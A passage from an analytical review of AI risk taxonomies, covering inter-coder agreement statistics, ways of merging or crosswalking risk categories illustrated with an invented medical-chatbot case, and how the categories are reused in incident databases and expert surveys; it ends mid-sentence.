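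Coders would sometimes disagree under any procedure. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, built a tool that uses the repository's taxonomy to assess which risks apply to a proposed use of AI, and looks for published evidence. Three experts checked 50 of its records, judging whether the risk scenario fitted the intended use, whether the evidence was relevant, and whether the tool had correctly read it as supporting or contradicting the risk. Pairs of experts agreed on 72% of the answers on average. Tirupathi and colleagues argue that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, since the answer depends partly on which harms they think are worth considering. Choosing a category for a written risk is a different task, and 72% is raw agreement on questions with only three possible answers. But the argument also applies to choosing categories,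 since whether a coder counts a law firm's reliance on a chatbot as "overreliance" depends on how much reliance the coder thinks is reasonable.

### How two other schemes tested their coders

Abercrombie and colleagues tested agreement between annotators while developing their harm taxonomy. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, members of the working group made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. A purpose-built tool showed them the definitions, drew a diagram of everyone's choices for each incident, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. The group discussed the incidents on which members disagreed, revised the definitions, and annotated again.

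Arguing over how to classify incidents is a good way to find unclear definitions, and the repository could have used a similar process. But the paper gives no value for alpha, so readers cannot tell how much the group agreed or whether agreement improved. A rising alpha would not necessarily show that the definitions had become clearer, because people who discuss the same kinds of incident every week learn one another's habits and may come to agree for reasons that aren't in the written definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy.

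In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) published much fuller results. Their taxonomy classifies how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents, in 32 subcategories such as "Incident Investigation" and "Content Safety Controls". GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled 6,893 records. Two people then labelled 300 of those records, assigning up to five labels to each, without seeing each other's labels or the model's. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts of shared and combined labels, treating each of the 32 subcategories as a yes-or-no decision.

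| Measure | Two people | Model and first person | Model and second person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Pooled Jaccard similarity | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Records with identical labels | 27% | 48% | 55% |
| Raw agreement on yes-or-no decisions | about 95% | about 97% | about 97% |

The figures in the first column all come from the same two people labelling the same 300 records, yet their agreement could be reported as 95% or 27%. Raw agreement is high (95%) because most of the 32 subcategories obviously don't apply to any given record. The share of records with identical labels is low (27%) because one extra label prevents a match. Kappa and Jaccard similarity fall between the two. A paper that reports only one of these four measures gives readers little idea of the others.

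The counts also imply that the first person assigned 1,083 labels and the second 1,265, about 17% more. Even if the second person had used every label the first one did, their Jaccard similarity could not have exceeded 0.86. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from how readily each person added labels, and the rest from which labels they thought fit. A rule such as "code only the main responses" might reduce the first part.

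A pooled kappa of 0.76 counts as "substantial" agreement on a conventional scale, but kappa for one subcategory, "Conflict of Interest Protections", was only 0.17. The pooled figure can be high despite this because Popchanovska and colleagues calculate it from the average observed and expected agreement over all 32 subcategories, and raw agreement on a rare subcategory is almost always high. Suppose two people each assign a rare label to five of 300 records, with only one record in common. They agree on 292 records, or 97%, but kappa is just 0.19. A user of the category cares which records belong in it, and the two people agree on only one of the nine records that either of them labelled.

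A single kappa for all 24 subdomains in the repository's taxonomy could look acceptable even if coders hardly agreed on when to assign the rare ones, such as AI welfare and competitive dynamics.

### Does agreement make the labels correct?

In both the company study and the incident-response study, the model agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with one another. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that the model's labels differ from human labels no more than people normally differ from one another, and that researchers can use the model's labels for analyses that add up thousands of records. They state that this does not show every label is correct.

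The inference has some merit. If people make different mistakes, an accurate coder will agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose a model labels 100 passages correctly and two people each mislabel ten, with no overlap. The people agree on 80 passages, and the model agrees with each of them on 90.

But the same figures can arise when the model is wrong. Suppose that, on 15 other passages, the model and both people take the word "bias" to mean discrimination, although the company meant a statistical error. The people still agree on 80 passages and the model still agrees with each of them on 90, but 15 of the model's labels are now wrong. The agreement figures show only that the model labels passages much as people do, including when people misread them.

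The people and the model could realistically make the same mistakes, because they often work from the same instructions. Popchanovska and colleagues gave their annotators the same prompt as the model, so that any differences would come only from interpretation. The prompt listed the subcategory names and some general rules, but not the researchers' rules for borderline cases. One of those rules limits the denial category to companies that explicitly reject responsibility or refuse to act, or that a source reports as avoiding the matter. It excludes companies that dispute a technical claim while fixing the problem. An annotator and a model that had seen only the name "Denial & Defensive-Based Actions" might agree on applying it to such a company, even though the rule forbids it.

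Errors can also enter before anyone assigns a label. The annotators read lists of actions that a model had extracted from news articles, not the articles. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared 375 of these statements with their sources for the researchers and judged 87% of them faithful. Most of the others had dropped a qualification or an attribution. If an article reports that a company may suspend a chatbot, but the list states that the company suspended it, the coders can all record a suspension. Kappa won't reflect this error because it measures only whether the coders agree.

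Adding up thousands of records helps only with errors that cancel out. If a model misses some privacy cases and wrongly labels about as many other cases as privacy, the privacy total will be roughly right. But a larger sample won't correct the totals if the model consistently labels one kind of incident as another, even though it reduces random error.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, show how large such errors can be. OWASP is a software security organisation, and its Top 10 ranks security risks in software built on language models. Three language models voted on which of 20 entries each of 6,639 incidents belonged to. A human reviewer then checked 1,200 of the incidents, recording a judgement on each before seeing the votes and a final decision afterwards. Precision, the share of incidents the models put in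 an entry that belonged there, ranged from 93% to 13%. The best entries included prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads. The worst entry covered weaknesses in the databases that let AI systems look up text by meaning.

Counting the models' labels would therefore have greatly overestimated that category, unless the models also missed many real cases. Lambros and Wilson correct each count for the models' estimated precision and recall. Their answer key is limited because the reviewer made the final decisions after seeing the models' votes, and all 323 additional spot checks of precision used technical security reports, so the error rate for news stories about AI harms remains unmeasured. They also classified 46 incidents curated by another OWASP group and reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

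These error rates don't apply directly to the repository, because its taxonomy is broader and people assigned its labels. Lambros and Wilson knew which of their categories to distrust because they had measured the error rate for each one, and the same method can be applied to the repository.

### What a validation study would need

The coders should be people who did not help build the taxonomy, and they should work only from the published definitions. If they need to ask the authors what a subdomain means, ordinary users will also find it unclear and will have no one to ask. At least three people should code every item without seeing the others' choices, because when only two coders disagree, it is hard to tell whether the category is unclear or one coder is interpreting it unusually.

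Different coders should also classify risks using the Causal Taxonomy. Saeri, Allaham and their colleagues and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* all tested the Domain Taxonomy, so there is no comparable figure for agreement on entity, intent or timing. Claims such as "42% of risks are attributed to AI systems" depend on these codes. The option "other" needs particular attention because it covers both shared and unclear causes.

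Coders should first list every subdomain that fits an entry and then choose the best one. Two people may both list misinformation and misuse for an entry on fake news, yet choose different ones as the best fit. The Jaccard similarity of their lists is then 1, but their agreement on the final label is 0. The taxonomy would be working as intended, and a tie-breaking rule or a second column for the other label would resolve the disagreement. If their lists had nothing in common, the definitions would need rewriting.

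A simple random sample would include too few items from the rare categories. Out of 500 rows, fewer than five would be about AI welfare. Lambros and Wilson had a single precision check for one of their categories, and the interval around the estimate ran from 3% to 78%. With 50 items per subdomain, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish subdomains with high agreement from those with low agreement. This would require 1,200 items, some of them from new documents because the repository has fewer than 50 rows on AI welfare. At a minute per item, three coders would need about 60 hours in total for the Domain Taxonomy. The results should include kappa for each subdomain and a table of the pairs of subdomains that coders confuse, since an overall figure would not show which definitions to fix.

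In a smaller exercise to test the extraction, two people could independently copy the risks out of the same ten documents and compare how many rows they produced. If one got 18 rows from a document and the other got 40, the repository's row counts would be unreliable even if every label were right.

Testing validity requires evidence from outside the group of coders. Slattery and colleagues already ask source-document authors for recommendations, and could also ask them whether the repository has put their categories in the right place. Another test would be to ask users to find every entry on a topic such as government surveillance by using the labels, and count how many they find. A subdomain could pass the agreement test but fail this one if coders consistently filed those entries where users wouldn't think to look.

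## Other ways to combine or link risk taxonomies

The AI Risk Repository puts each risk into one subdomain. Other teams have merged, linked or split risk categories in ways that keep different distinctions. In an invented case for comparing these approaches, a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can take aspirin for a headache. The chatbot says it is safe, he takes the aspirin, and he is hospitalized with internal bleeding. A coder following Slattery and colleagues' rules would probably file this risk under false or misleading information, and the label would not show that the man trusted the answer.

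### Merging policies line by line

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built a taxonomy from policies instead of research papers. They used eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies in which nine AI developers set out what people may not do with their models. Unlike best-fit synthesis, their method did not start from an existing framework. They read every line by hand, because they worried that a language model would make things up. They copied out each risk that a policy named, reworded the ones that overlapped, and grouped similar risks into wider categories, also by hand. The resulting taxonomy has four top-level categories, which are divided into 16 groups, then 45 smaller groups, and finally 314 narrow categories.

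For example, OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it, while Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of medicine and misleading claims of expertise in health. Zeng and colleagues treat these as the same risk in slightly different words. They place it under "advice in heavily regulated industries", which they group with automated decision-making as an "operational misuse".

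The aspirin answer fits this category, but so would a correct answer, because the rules concern who gives the advice and who checks it. The difference in wording between OpenAI's and Google's rules may matter more than Zeng and colleagues suggest. If a doctor approves every answer, the chatbot complies with OpenAI's rule, but it complies with Google's only if the arrangement doesn't count as unlicensed practice. A reader who sees only the merged category would not know about OpenAI's exception for reviewed advice.

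The four levels help with differences in detail, since a user can compare policies at whichever level suits them. However, 42% of the 314 categories come from combining lists. Zeng and colleagues combined every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, which gave 72 categories, and three discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60. Adding a 21st characteristic would therefore create three more categories. The combinations still make a good checklist for testers, who might remember race and gender but forget pregnancy.

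A taxonomy built from policies also reflects the aims of the people who wrote those policies. Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy includes "subverting state power", although they say that Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies avoid such risks amount to censorship. The merged categories also don't show how binding a rule is. The two EU laws in the collection mention 23 of the 45 mid-level categories, counting their recitals, which explain the laws but have no legal force. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven.

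### Listing risks and their sources separately

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues searched the research literature for dangers that could affect a whole society or economy. They found 1,781 records, removed duplicates, had three people screen the remaining 1,452, and kept 86 documents. From these they listed 13 systemic risks and, separately, 50 sources that contribute to them. For example, environmental damage is a risk, and the energy used to train AI is a source.

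One man's internal bleeding isn't a systemic risk, but the same wrong answer given to millions of patients could be. At least three of the 50 sources would then apply:

- AI models may be unable to generate accurate information.
- People tend to trust a system's output without checking it, which is called automation bias.
- Organisations choose to rely heavily on AI in critical sectors such as healthcare.

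This separates the chatbot's error from the patient's trust, which the repository's single label cannot do. But the injuries don't clearly fit any of the 13 risks. None is harm to public health, even though the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues adopt, mentions it. "Information" is probably the closest. Unlike the repository, they have a category for large-scale harm to animals, though that category also covers the development of AI that can suffer.

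The lists come from a rapid review, which Uuk and colleagues planned to replace with more careful coding. The tables don't link sources to risks, so a reader can't look up which of the 50 sources lead to, say, the erosion of democracy. The distinction between risks and sources is also unclear in places. "Governance" is listed as a risk and "rapid development outpacing regulation" as a source, but either could describe a regulator that can't keep up.

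### Removing duplicates with software

*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Pooja Rao and colleagues, draws on many more documents than a team could merge line by line. Rao and colleagues collected model cards, the documentation that developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 64,116 had a section on risks, but 96% of the sections were exact copies of others. They kept 2,672 distinct cards, had GPT-4o extract the risks as short phrases, and used two measures to look for near-duplicates.

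Fuzzy matching compares spelling. Programs calculate the score in several ways, and a common one is:

score = 100 × 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters that two phrases share in the same order, and T is the total number of characters in both. Identical phrases score 100.

Embedding similarity compares meaning. A language model turns each phrase into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and it has learned to give phrases with similar meanings similar vectors. The similarity of vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

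cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If two entries had a fuzzy score of at least 75 and an embedding similarity above 0.85, Rao and colleagues treated them as duplicates and kept the longer one. They chose these thresholds by trying them on 5% of the data.

Suppose two entries are "Gives false medical advice from old data" and "Gives false medical advice from poisoned data". They have 40 and 45 characters and share 39, so their fuzzy score is 100 × 78/85, or about 92. Their embeddings would probably also be close, since both entries are about bad data and false medical advice. If the similarity is above 0.85, the program deletes the entry on old data because it is shorter.

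The two phrases describe different problems. Old data results from neglect, and the developer can fix it with an update. Poisoned data results from an attacker's tampering, so the developer needs better security. Old data would probably count as unintentional under the repository's Causal Taxonomy, and poisoned data as intentional.

The automatic step is also likely to miss duplicates. "Misinforms patients" means almost the same as "Gives false medical advice", but the two phrases share so few characters that they score far below 75, and both stay in the catalogue. Requiring both measures prevents some wrong deletions but leaves many paraphrases in place, which may be why Rao and colleagues found the step only "partially effective".

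They then removed the remaining duplicates by hand. One researcher compared the entries within each subdomain of the repository's taxonomy, keeping details specific to a model or dataset, and another checked the deletions, which left 2,863 risks. Reading the entries is a much better safeguard than a threshold, but this review could only find duplicates that had the same subdomain label. If one entry about the aspirin answer was under false information and another under overreliance, the reviewer would not have compared them.

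### Letting a model invent the labels

Software can also propose the categories themselves. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) studied what British companies write about AI in their annual reports and sorted the risks into ten fixed categories. To check whether they had missed any, they gave a language model 100 passages about AI risks and asked it to label them in its own words. It produced usable output for 96 passages, with 107 different labels. Many of these were further examples of the jangle error, such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk".

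Reducing the labels by hand left eight themes. Six matched the fixed categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones. Four fixed categories did not appear among the themes: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact, and national security.

A company's warning about answers like the one on aspirin would belong under operational and technical failures, which include hallucinations and unreliable output. This category's disappearance is odd because it was the third most common in the main analysis, appearing in 24% of all 2025 reports and so in about 59% of those that mentioned an AI risk. The category is unlikely to have been missing from 96 passages by chance. More likely, somebody combining the labels by hand put those for unreliable systems into another theme, such as data governance.

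Jaworski and Sutton conclude only that their ten categories omit no major theme in the sample, and note that the test does not validate the four absent categories. They add that so many near-duplicate labels would make it impractical to track risks from year to year. The model named each risk, but they still had to decide which names meant the same thing, which is the hard part of building a taxonomy.

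### Linking categories without merging them

A crosswalk is a table that links the categories of one taxonomy to those of another and leaves both unchanged. The simplest kind has two columns, like the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that lists each function of its AI Risk Management Framework next to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. This format shows that two items are related, but not whether they mean the same thing.

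IBM's crosswalks also record the type of each link. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy and a free tool, now called AI Atlas Nexus, that stores it alongside other taxonomies and the links between them. The tool uses five types of link from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies. The meanings below follow IBM's *Class*, a technical page on how the tool stores a risk, and the examples are from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*.

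| Link | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | The two can replace each other in a wide range of searches | "Impact on the environment" (IBM) to NIST's environmental impacts |
| Close | They can replace each other in some searches | "Toxic output" (IBM) to "Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" (NIST) |
| Broad | The second is wider | "Evasion attack" (IBM) to NIST's information security |
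| Narrow | The second is narrower | "Dangerous, violent, or hateful content" (NIST) to "Harmful code generation" (IBM) |
| Related | They are associated in some other way | "Toxic output" (IBM) to "Violent crimes" (MLCommons) |

IBM's taxonomy has at least three entries for the aspirin case. "Hallucination" covers the false statement. "Incomplete advice" covers advice a model gives without enough information, such as incorrect medical advice. "Over-reliance" covers the man's trust in the answer. The taxonomy also lists NIST's term "confabulation" as related to hallucination, so a user can find both terms without either organisation changing its vocabulary.

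*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the tool on a medical chatbot. The user describes the chatbot, and a language model picks out likely risks from one of nine taxonomies for the user to review. One result is "confabulation", which the tool shows with its original definition, linked risks from other taxonomies, and suggested controls and tests. The repository would give the same user a list of entries on false information but no links to tests.

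Crosswalks can also preserve disagreement about how serious a risk is. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes one that covers the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and an ISO management standard, and records a system's assessment under each. A medical chatbot could then be recorded as legally high-risk even if a hospital measured very few errors.

Each link is a judgement, and some of IBM's are doubtful. "Harmful code generation" includes code that unintentionally affects other systems, such as a faulty script that deletes a customer database. Such code is neither violent nor hateful, so the category doesn't fit inside the NIST one. IBM also links "Impact on the environment" to the repository's label "post-deployment", although IBM's description of the risk mentions training as well as operation. Slattery and colleagues coded a very similar entry as "other" for that reason.

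Some links also mean less than they seem to. The tool connects 17 IBM risks to the repository's causal label "AI", including hallucination, incomplete advice, copyright infringement and impact on the environment. These risks have little in common beyond being attributed to an AI system. According to BioPortal, a library of biomedical vocabularies, exact links can be chained, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A also matches C. Related links can't be chained this way, and software that chains them anyway could connect hallucination to impact on the environment.

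IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains that people can link risks by hand or have the tool suggest links with embeddings or a language model. Embeddings reintroduce the problem of matching risks that are worded similarly but have different causes, and IBM calls human verification "essential". Each link can include its author, date and justification, so a user who doubts it can at least see who made it and how.

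### Taking a risk apart

Instead of choosing a category for the aspirin case, one can record its parts. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe the AI Risk Ontology, or AIRO, which has separate classes for the parts of a risk and defines the links between them. In the hospital case, the record might look like this:

| Part | In the aspirin case |
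| --- | --- |
| Risk source | The training data contains outdated advice on drug interactions |
| Risk | The chatbot may tell a patient that a dangerous combination is safe |
| Consequence | The patient takes aspirin with a blood thinner |
| Impact | The patient suffers internal bleeding |

The source gives rise to the risk, the risk has a consequence, and the consequence has an impact. With enough records linked this way, a hospital could search for every risk that ends in bodily injury, whatever its cause. The repository's labels don't allow this search because no subdomain is specifically for injuries.

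A second resource, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies terms for these classes, taken from the AI Act and international standards. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the Act while it was still changing. They later had both resources added to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group maintains. The two resources cover AI systems but not general-purpose models, so in the aspirin case the record would describe the medical chatbot, not the language model behind it.

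Coders still have to use judgement when they apply the classes. One might call swallowing the aspirin the consequence, while another might treat it as part of the risk and record the bleeding as the consequence. Many source documents also describe only one part, so most of the record would be empty.

More structure doesn't help with every task. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026), language models used linked records to answer 42 questions about AI policies. A set of types invented by a model worked at least as well as a fixed set based on AIRO. Jaworski and Sutton had trouble with invented labels because they wanted to count risks over several years, but near-duplicate labels matter less when the aim is to find the right passage.

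Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, separate a risk from the mechanisms by which it appears. Eticas audits AI systems, and its taxonomy has 70 subcategories in ten categories, with links to 18 other frameworks. The main worked example is the leak of personal information, which has three mechanisms:

- **Disclosure**: the model reveals personal data that someone entered while using it.
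- **Memorization**: the model repeats personal data from its training.
- **Cross-customer contamination**: one customer's data reaches another customer.

The distinction affects the grade because the two risks have different thresholds. Disclosure gets the worst severity rating when the model leaks data in 60% of trials, but the threshold for memorization is 30%, because the people affected don't know that the model has their data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe these thresholds as a first attempt. They apply the disclosure thresholds to published results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials after seeing zero, one and three examples of a model doing so. The average of 45% would hide the fact that the model revealed addresses only after seeing examples.

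The same approach would suit the aspirin case. False medical advice would be one risk, and old data and poisoned data would be two of its mechanisms. A taxonomy could then keep both without treating them as duplicates or unrelated risks, and a tester could check for each separately. However, outsiders can't see how Eticas would handle this case because it publishes its mechanisms and thresholds only in worked examples.

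One of the public links from the leak example to other frameworks looks too strong. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the leak of personal information an exact match for the repository's privacy subdomain, but that subdomain also includes correct guesses about a person, which a model can make without leaking anything. They also call the leak an exact match for a clause on personal data in the taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues. Since two categories that exactly match a third are taken to match each other, software could conclude that the whole privacy subdomain means the same as that one clause.

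### What the extra detail costs

The methods keep and lose different parts of the aspirin case.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it keeps | What it can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging policies by hand | 24 policies | 314 categories on four levels | Nobody qualified checked the advice | The advice was false |
| Separate lists of risks and sources | 86 documents | 13 risks and 50 sources | The chatbot's error and the man's trust | The injury |
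| Removing duplicates with software | 2,672 model cards | 2,863 risks | The longer wording | The cause |
| Typed crosswalk | Existing taxonomies | The same taxonomies with links | Every original definition | Nothing, but links may mislead |
| Ontology | Descriptions of AI uses and their risks | Linked records | Source, consequence and impact | Whatever the description leaves out |
| Risks with mechanisms | Audit experience and other frameworks | 70 subcategories with mechanisms | How the advice went wrong | What happened to the patient |

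Links take the most work to make and maintain. Connecting every pair among n taxonomies requires n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, which is 36 for the nine in IBM's tool and 2,701 for the repository's 74 source documents. Linking each taxonomy only to a central one requires far fewer, but every comparison then loses any distinction that the central taxonomy lacks. Links also go out of date when taxonomies change. For example, Eticas has since broadened its category for leaks of personal information and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The old identifier redirects to the new one, so somebody now has to check whether each link marked as an exact match is still correct.

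These approaches also make risks harder to count. In the repository, each classified risk counts once, but in IBM's taxonomy, the aspirin case could count under hallucination, incomplete advice and over-reliance. In an ontology, old data, poisoned data and an invented fact could be three sources of the same injury, so the total depends on whether one counts sources or impacts. IBM's records also mark some pairs as both "close" and "related", so adding up the links would count those pairs twice.

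The links, like category labels, need agreement tests, and Bagehorn and colleagues don't report one. Two people could separately go through all 1,608 pairings of IBM's 67 risks with the repository's 24 subdomains and choose one of the five link types, or none, for each. At a minute per pair, this would take each person about 27 hours.

Most pairs have no connection, so raw agreement would look high even if people disagreed about which pairs to link. The test should measure agreement on the pairs that at least one person linked, and report how often people confuse each type of link with another. Mistaking "close" for "exact" hardly matters to someone browsing for related risks who reads both definitions, but it can mislead a program that follows exact links automatically.

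## How merged categories are reused in incident data, surveys and company studies

Slattery and colleagues made their categories to sort what authors had written about AI risks. Other researchers now use them to count incidents, ask experts how much harm to expect, and record which risks companies admit to. Even a category that sorts papers well may be a poor unit of measurement.

### Labels for things that happened

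The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. According to its *List of taxonomies*, the database hosts three classification schemes, and the people who contributed each scheme are responsible for it. One scheme is the MIT taxonomy, for which Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT, produced the labels automatically. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to read the reports and classify each incident by risk and by severity of harm.

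The causal labels on the database's website cover 988 incidents.

| Factor | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

"Other" accounts for about 1% of each factor, compared with 15% to 27% in the first release of the repository. This may be partly because events come with more detail than one-line risks. But news reports often leave intent unclear, and a model that has to choose a label may choose one anyway. The MIT labels are not marked as "known" or "potential", but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the labels are in another scheme in the database, which covers the goals, methods and failures of AI systems.

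Timing means something different for an incident than for a risk. The hiring tool from the earlier example picks up its bias in training, so a risk entry about skewed hiring records would be labeled "pre-deployment". But no applicant can lose an interview to that bias, and no journalist can report it, until an employer uses the tool. The "post-deployment" label on 97% of incidents therefore mostly shows when the harm became visible. Testing before release still matters, because developers could have caught some of these problems in training.

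Intent is even harder to code. An outcome counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. For a risk taken from a paper, the coder can go by the paper's wording, but for an event, the coder has to judge what particular people wanted, and the label depends on whose goal the coder considers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* mentions an incident in which scammers used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The scammers intended this outcome, but the makers of the video software probably didn't.

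The totals also show that "intentional" cannot simply mean that a person wanted the harm. At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents must have "AI" as their entity, because only 289 incidents have the entity "human" or "other". Some of the 127 may involve systems that worked as designed, such as surveillance software, and others may be labelling errors.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether taxonomies of possible risks can be adapted to incidents, and how to resolve the mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of past events. The difficulty is visible in the domain labels, where the five most common domains account for 948 incidents. If each incident has one domain, that leaves about 40 for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harms together. Power centralization, declining job quality and weak regulation do not happen on a particular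 day, so an incident database will contain few of them however serious they become.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as one incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs or affects many people through one model should count once or many times. For example, a thousand identical scam calls could be counted as one case of fraud or as a thousand.

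### Reading trends from the labels

MIT also runs its own AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the same database, using a language-model pipeline that the company Arcola AI runs. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. The 988 labels on the database's own site are consistent with this, but the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the tracker covers every incident.

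The tracker's website reports that between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, while the share attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell. A category's share can fall while its number of incidents rises, so the second trend doesn't show that AI systems have become more reliable. For example, if robustness failures made up 40 of 100 incidents in one year and 60 of 300 in a later year, their share would halve from 40% to 20%, although their number had risen by half.

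About half of the tracker's incidents are intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, compared with 42% of the 988 on the database's site. Recent incidents may include more scams, journalists may have become more interested in scams, or the two sets of labels may differ, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which. TIME reported that journalists cover only some real-world incidents, and not all of those reach the database. The MIT AI Risk Repository acknowledges this sampling bias and warns that some incidents are probably still misclassified.

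The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot check on ten incidents, one from each domain and one more from each of the three most common domains. Ten incidents are enough to find obvious faults in the pipeline but not to establish its accuracy. Even if the model had matched the experts on all ten, the 95% interval for its true agreement rate would extend down to 69%. A sample of ten also leaves at least 14 of the 24 subdomains untested. The update also states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article will follow.

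### The same taxonomy with different news

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the taxonomy to a much larger dataset, drawn from news in several languages. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents among about 683 million news records. Grouping reports of the same event left 54,386 incidents. Another language model, fine-tuned on about four-fifths of a set of 2,285 labelled incidents, assigned the categories.

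These results differ a good deal from those in the AI Incident Database. Zhang and colleagues list only their six most common subdomains, and the database's site lists only five, so some figures in the table are upper limits. RiskNet also allows several domain labels per incident, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

| Subdomain | AI Incident Database | RiskNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 20% |
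| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 20% | 12% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 12% | Below 6% |
| False or misleading information | 11% | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | At most 9% | 18% |

Differences in sources could explain much of the disagreement between the two datasets. Two-thirds of RiskNet's incident reports come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. The datasets differ on whether discrimination or cyberattacks are the more common AI problem, and neither is a random sample of AI incidents.

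RiskNet's classifier is also weak at the subdomain level. Its 93% accuracy counts a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, and if a typical incident has one or two of 25 possible labels, a program that never assigned any label would score between 92% and 96%. The classifier's macro-averaged F1 score is 0.37. Two experts who reviewed the labelled set reached a kappa of 0.74, but a language model had proposed the labels first, which probably raised their agreement.

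Zhang and colleagues also dropped "other" from the causal factors, leaving two options for each and eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). This changes few totals because "other" is rare in the incident database, but every incident with an unknown cause must now fit one of the eight combinations.

### Errors that spread with the categories

Researchers who reuse the taxonomy sometimes misdescribe it. Zhang and colleagues credit it to the MIT Media Lab, although the repository comes from the University of Queensland and a different MIT group, FutureTech. They also say it has 25 subdomains. The current version has 24, and the AI Incident Database, through which they say they know the taxonomy, lists 23. They may have counted "Other", a category they mention in their advice to users, as the 25th, but they don't explain the number where they introduce it. They also include the repository among resources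 that document AI incidents, although it documents what authors think could go wrong.

The incident database lists 23 subdomains, which it calls "domains". This matches the repository's first release, but the list lacks multi-agent risks, a subdomain the repository team added later. If several pricing programs raised prices together, the incident would have to go under another heading. A researcher who searched the labels for multi-agent incidents would find none, even if the database contained some.

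*The AI Model Risk Catalog* has two errors of this kind. Rao and colleagues write that Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy has three axes: entity, intentionality and timing. Yampolskiy used only two, timing and cause, and Slattery and colleagues later split cause into entity and intent. A reader who relied on the catalog could cite Yampolskiy and the repository as independent sources for the three-part scheme, although Slattery and colleagues made it by revising Yampolskiy's taxonomy.

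Rao and colleagues also describe the repository as having 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The release with 43 documents had 777 rows, so the larger number probably comes from a later version. The error is harmless in itself, but dividing 967 by 43 gives 22 or 23 risks per document instead of 18. Papers that use the repository could avoid most of these problems by giving the date of the version they used.

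### What experts rate when they rate a subdomain

An incident database can't measure harm that hasn't happened yet, so another way to compare risks is to ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using a three-round Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in each round without knowing who gave which answer. After each round they see the group's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and seeing each other's reasons can resolve disagreements that come from reading a definition differently. Disagreements that remain after the last round are more likely to be about the risk itself.

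The experts rated severity for the subdomains they knew best. They spread probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These five had the highest average severity:

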